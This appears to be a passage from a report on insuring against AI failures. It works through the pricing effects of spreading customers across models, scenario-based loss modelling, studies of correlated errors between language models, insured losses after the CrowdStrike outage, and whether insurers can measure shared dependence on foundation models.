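Spreading customers over several models can lower the price of insurance without reducing the cover. Suppose the 5,000 exposed policyholders in the example are split equally among five models. Each model has a 1% yearly chance of a serious fault, the faults are independent, and 40% of a failed model's users claim $1 million each. A serious fault in one model then produces 400 claims and costs $400 million.

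Expected payouts remain $20 million a year, or $2,000 for each of the 10,000 policies. The insurer pays out more often, about once every 20 years instead of once every 100, but two or more models fail in the same year only about once every 1,000 years. The insurer can therefore meet a 99.5% solvency standard for these faults with $400 million instead of $2 billion. At 8%, that capital costs $32 million a year, or $3,200 per policy. The total extra charge per policy falls from $18,000 to $5,200.

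| | One model | One model, $200,000 sublimit | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one event | $2 billion | $400 million | $400 million |
| Expected payout per policy | $2,000 | $400 | $2,000 |
| Extra charge per policy | $18,000 | $3,600 | $5,200 |
| Charge per dollar of expected payout | $9.00 | $9.00 | $2.60 |

Including the basic $10,000, a policy now costs $15,200, about 1.27 times its expected payout of $12,000. The ratio was 2.3 with one model. In Kousky and Cooke's model, many homeowners still bought insurance at 1.26 times the expected loss.

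The assumption of an equal split favors the insurer. If one model had 40% of the exposed customers, its failure would cost $800 million, and the extra charge would be $8,400. Accumulation limits would make the split more even, but only by making cover scarcer for users of the most popular model.

The saving disappears if all five models share a flaw. One fault would again produce 2,000 claims and cost $2 billion, and the extra charge would return to $18,000. This can happen even if the models share only some of their flaws. If a flaw common to all five accounted for just over half of each model's 1% risk, a 99.5% standard would require the insurer to hold the full $2 billion. If it accounted for less than half, the insurer could comply by holding $400 million, but would be $1.6 billion short if the common flaw appeared.

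### Scenarios in place of claims records

Insurers have too few past claims to estimate these losses statistically, so they use scenario models. The modeler specifies an event, such as a two-day outage at one provider, and identifies the customers who depend on it. The modeler then estimates how many of them would suffer a loss and how large it would be, and applies the deductibles, limits and exclusions in their policies. The result is an estimate of what the insurer would pay if the event happened.

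CyberCube's framework helps with choosing the event. It groups AI losses into six families, each of which can fall under several kinds of insurance.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example given by CyberCube |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design of the AI creates legal exposure | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
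| Automated decision failure | AI makes a bad decision itself | Air Canada's chatbot offering a refund that did not exist |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | AI creates new ways to exploit people and machines | A deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
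| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the shared AI technology fails or becomes unavailable | The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 |

Laux and colleagues count the sixth family among the most systemic because one event could affect every user of a model. Losses from the other families can accumulate too. A deepfake fraud usually targets one company, but an AI-enabled worm could attack many at once, and a shared model could give the same bad information to thousands of firms.

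CyberCube suggests that insurers draw up a grid of the six families and 11 types of policy, and mark each combination as covered, excluded or unclear. An insurer that does this will know where to look for stacked limits, but not yet how much it could lose, because the framework categorizes events without estimating losses.

The Lloyd's Market Association drew up 65 AI loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance, surveyed its members in 2025, and published results for four of them in January 2026. Respondents rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on how plausible it was and on how much of a typical policy limit it might use up. The association multiplied the two ratings to get an overall impact score out of 25.

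Bad professional advice from AI scored highest, at 10.72, followed by system downtime caused by an AI malfunction, at 9.82. Both scores count as moderate. In the professional advice scenario, 58% of respondents thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and some of the four scenarios drew very few responses (the minimum for inclusion was six).

The ratings also concern individual losses, so they are little help in assessing accumulation. The Lloyd's Market Association list does include a systemic failure of automated vehicles, but two entries on the aggregation of casualty and property risks are marked as removed. The association compares reliance on AI with reliance on junior staff and adds that the difference "might be a matter of scale". That difference is central to accumulation, because junior accountants at a thousand firms seldom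 make the same mistake in the same week, while a flaw in a model they all use could affect every firm at once.

Lloyd's has published much larger loss figures for other events, such as its 2023 scenario in which a cyberattack on payments causes a $3.5 trillion global economic loss. Its 2024 report on generative AI covers cyber threats. Neither estimates the cost of a foundation model failing. Lloyd's is now updating its cyber disaster scenarios, and Turk acknowledges that without historical catastrophe losses, cyber assumptions are "widely open to interpretation".

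Even without claims data, a scenario can show which policies would cover an event and which assumptions matter most. In the one-model example, the loss is $1 billion if 20% of users claim, $2 billion if 40% do, and $4 billion if 80% do. An insurer that can afford to lose only $400 million would need a tight accumulation limit in all three cases.

A scenario does not give the yearly probability of the event, which the example assumed to be 1%. Without that probability, an insurer can limit its exposure but cannot calculate a fair price. This helps explain why insurers have been quicker to cap AI losses than to offer large amounts of cover.

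## What the evidence shows about shared failures

In the earlier example, spreading customers over five models lowered the price of cover because the models' faults were independent. Real models' faults may be correlated. How much policies pay when shared technology breaks also matters, as does whether insurers can see which customers depend on which model.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

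*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two randomly chosen wrong answers would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

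Using models from different companies reduced shared failures only a little. In the larger set, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, after adjusting for other traits. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An insurer with customers on both models would have had little diversification, despite counting two providers.

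Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two strangers would often pick the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were to models in general, and counted only the shared failure beyond what that estimate predicted. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible.

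Similarity in the meaning of two models' ordinary answers barely predicted how alike the models failed, and the most and least similar pairs both scored about 0.14. Shared patterns in how the models put text together were a better predictor, measured by how much one model's text helped a file-compression program compress the other's. The pairs with the most shared patterns scored 0.167 and those with the fewest scored 0.086. An insurer that could steer customers toward models with fewer shared patterns might therefore halve the excess, but some would remain.

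The correction also discounts errors that insurers care about. If nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the method treats that answer as tempting and gives the agreement less weight. Yet an error that every model makes is the one most likely to produce claims everywhere. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the estimated similarity between models can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. An insurer has less freedom in these choices because it needs to study the models its customers use, on the tasks they use them for.

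Programming is closer to such tasks than exam questions are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores how much failures overlap between programs written by different models, where 0 means the failures are independent. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, and the most correlated, Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. Stronger models failed in more distinct ways, which conflicts with what Kim and colleagues found. Stronger models may avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models share, so that their remaining mistakes are more varied. The conflict matters to insurers because businesses mostly buy the stronger models.

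*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote gave less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Using five real models instead of one therefore improves reliability, but by less than it does in the insurance example.

The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Much of this correlation would probably appear between any competent forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes of some questions in training.

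None of these figures can be used as r in the variance formula, because they measure existing weaknesses. An insurer needs to know how often a fault appears in several models in the same year and leads to claims. A better test would give every leading model the same invoices, contracts and tax questions after each update and record which new errors appear in more than one model.

### What the Zurich interviews add

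*The AI Resilience Challenge*, published by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen on November 23, 2026, examines how separate AI systems can fail together. The university's researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). The report distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many companies rely on a common provider, model or piece of infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic, even if no provider has an outage. An accumulation limit for each provider addresses concentration but does not address correlation.

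The report sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread.

| Zone | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing policies can in principle cover |
| 2 | Losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision pathways |
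| 4 | Systemic losses whose scale and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance |

A long outage at one provider seems to belong in zone 2. A tax error that several models share could start in zone 3 and end in zone 4. Risks can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or get better at recovering from failures. The report lists rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and tougher documentation requirements as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. By that standard, Verisk's and W. R. Berkley's exclusions are already a warning, though insurers also exclude risks simply because they are new.

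The interviews show what experts believe, and nearly three-quarters of these experts work for one insurer. The interviews do not measure correlation, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not estimate how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The comparisons of model errors are better evidence that separate systems fail in similar ways. The interviews help explain where an insurer might look for links between failures.

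### What insurers paid after the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. The resulting outage affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure that Willard (2024) reports. The outage is a useful precedent for a bad update to a shared AI model, although AI did not cause it.

In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that. In *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. According to Carrier Management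 (2024), Joshua Motta, the chief executive of the cyber insurer Coalition, wrote on the company's blog that he did not expect losses on the scale of natural catastrophes.

| Estimate by | Insured loss | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | $270 million to $960 million | Total from its cyber model |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Cyber insurance |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber insurance worldwide |
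| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 only |

These are all early estimates. CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance, but its loss estimates were only 3% to 10% of the about $15 billion in annual global cyber premiums.

Policy terms explain much of the gap between economic and insured loss. Business interruption cover usually starts only after a waiting period, which Guy Carpenter put at 4 to 12 hours for cyber policies. CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly, so many firms had a chance to recover before the period ended. Policyholders also bear the first part of each loss, called the retention, and the policy stops paying at its limit. In *CrowdStrike outage*, the law firm Clayton Utz advised policyholders to check whether their policies set a lower limit for widespread events.

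Suppose an outage costs a firm $100,000 an hour for 20 hours, a total of $2 million. Its policy has an eight-hour waiting period, a $250,000 retention and a $500,000 limit. If the policy covers only the last 12 hours, the covered loss is $1.2 million. Subtracting the retention leaves $950,000, and the limit caps the payment at $500,000, a quarter of what the firm lost. If the outage had lasted seven hours, the firm would have lost $700,000 and received nothing.

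Insurers coped with CrowdStrike partly because their customers bore most of the cost. By comparison, insurance covered 48% of losses from natural hazards in 2025, according to Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026). But the industry could have paid much more. The Fortune 500's entire $5.4 billion loss equals 36% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. Paying all of it on top of ordinary claims might have wiped out the year's profit without exhausting the market's capacity to pay. This moderately supports the view that insurers can carry a shared failure, but a fault in a leading AI model could reach far more than 1% of policyholders.

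A later outage may have cost more in total. Insurance Business, citing industry assessments, reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. It does not name the provider, but the event may be the November 18 disruption at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Reinsurance News' *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* lists the Cloudflare disruption among several serious outages that year.

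The $5 billion to $15 billion range appears to be an economic loss, so it is more comparable to the $5.4 billion figure for CrowdStrike than to the insured estimates in the table. The comparison is loose because the CrowdStrike figure covers only the Fortune 500. If policies paid the same 10% to 20%, insurers would pay between $500 million and $3 billion of the November loss. They could easily pay a smaller share if service returned before most waiting periods ended.

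### No mass AI claim so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an AI failure that produced claims across many policies. Even the Zurich report uses CrowdStrike as its example of a shared technology failure. Some claims may have escaped notice because insurers with silent AI exposure can record them as ordinary cyber or professional liability losses. But a loss of several hundred million dollars from one model would be hard to miss.

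In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release, as Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) recounts, and gave access only to vetted partners. Most businesses never had Mythos, so restricting it could not interrupt their processes. The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 is closer to what insurers fear. Laux and colleagues list it as a dependency failure but attach no loss to it.

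Outages are also weak evidence about wrong outputs. Everyone notices an outage, and most of the losses end soon after service returns. If a model gives bad tax advice, correcting the model does not fix the returns that accountants have already filed. Waiting periods do not limit the insurer's losses either, since a professional liability policy pays for harm to a client however briefly the model was wrong. The low insured share of losses after CrowdStrike is therefore a poor guide to what insurers would pay after a shared error.

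### Correlated errors and correlated losses

The same model mistake can be harmless at a firm that has a person check the output or uses it only for a draft, but expensive at a firm that lets the model send payments. The CrowdStrike update was identical for every customer, yet Parametrix estimated the average loss at $6 million for a Fortune 500 manufacturer and $143 million for an airline.

In the earlier example, a fault in one model led 40% of its 5,000 users to claim $1 million each. Suppose instead that all 5,000 receive the same wrong answer but only 2% of them, at random, suffer a $1 million loss. The insurer pays 100 claims, or $100 million, instead of $2 billion. The errors are perfectly correlated, but the claims they cause have a correlation of only about 0.02. These claims would still double the portfolio's usual yearly total of $100 million, but an insurer could plan for that.

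A legal ruling that applies to many firms could make their losses correlated again. If a court decided that firms owe compensation for an error most of them had considered harmless, the share of users with a claim could rise from 2% to 40%, and the cost would return to $2 billion. The ruling could also apply to work the firms did years earlier, to which they can no longer add a human check.

Hiring shows how shared failures might happen. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. But Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control* reports on a Stanford-led study of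 four million job applications that found "clear racial disparities" in AI hiring tools, with employers using the same models.

A successful lawsuit against one employer would give rejected applicants elsewhere an argument they could reuse. Each employer could still defend itself on its own facts, such as how much weight its recruiters gave to the model's ranking. Insurers would learn how much these differences matter from a record that traced one known error through many firms and showed which suffered losses and which then faced claims.

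### Can insurers measure their exposure?

Gallagher Re argues that insurers can learn little about risk from the usual tests of AI models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives Gallagher Re's examples: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. When the leading models all score near the top, insurers can no longer use the scores to separate good risks from bad ones. Developers also train models on material from the tests, which raises scores without making the models more reliable at work.

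Small differences between high scores can still matter. A model that scores 98% makes half as many errors as one that scores 96%, and an insurer would care about that if the test resembled its customers' work. Gallagher Re's more serious objection is that tests usually don't resemble that work. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker wants evaluators to test systems with real inputs, under attack and after updates, and to measure how consistent the systems' decisions are and whether failures could correlate across deployments.

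Kim and colleagues and Tieman and Markou both found shared failures by comparing models' answers question by question, since benchmark scores alone do not measure correlation. Cost is not much of an obstacle to general tests. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of them on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Lack of access can be an obstacle, however. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, worries about models such as Mythos that most independent evaluators cannot test, which he calls a fourth category beside open-source, open-weight and proprietary models. This is less of a problem for accumulation risk, because few policyholders depend on a model that few can use.

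Customers' indirect dependence on a model is even harder to measure. A law firm's insurance application might name the vendor of its document software but not the foundation model the software uses, and the vendor can switch models during the policy year. Munich Re lists poor visibility of suppliers as one of the main limitations in managing this kind of risk, and says insurers may need to adapt their accumulation models as companies come to depend on the same systems.

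Cyber insurers have some tools for tracing shared failures. After the CrowdStrike outage, CyberCube's *CrowdStrike Fallout Underscores How Single Point of Failure Technologies Create Widespread Disruption* promoted a service that maps the technology suppliers of an insurer's customers and identifies which customers a failure could affect. Yet CyberCube's upper estimate of the insured loss was almost four times its lower one, even though everyone knew which product had failed and when. An AI error that emerges slowly, in products from dozens of vendors, would be harder to trace.

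Insurers' models of such events also rely heavily on judgment. Actuarial Post's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports that Munich Re and CyberCube surveyed 93 cybersecurity professionals for a study of systemic events. The rating agency AM Best found that insurers' assumptions about how cyber losses accumulate still vary widely, according to Insurance Business's *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*. Two insurers with the same customers could therefore set very different accumulation limits.

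Better records would narrow these differences. PERILS, which compiles industry loss data, helps run an index of US cyber events that cost insurers more than $500 million and affect several insurers and policyholders. It publishes an estimate within six months of an event and updates it for up to three years. The index would include a severe AI outage, but it counts only losses under policies that expressly cover cyber risks, so it could miss a wave of professional liability or discrimination claims over wrong outputs.

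CSIS proposes a federal AI incident database modeled on the one US aviation workers use to report safety problems, and considers it the cheapest of its four recommendations. To help with accumulation risk, the database would need to record the underlying model and version as well as the product that failed. Before the database exists, insurers could test their own knowledge by picking one model, predicting which customers a one-day outage would disrupt, and checking the list against those customers' suppliers.
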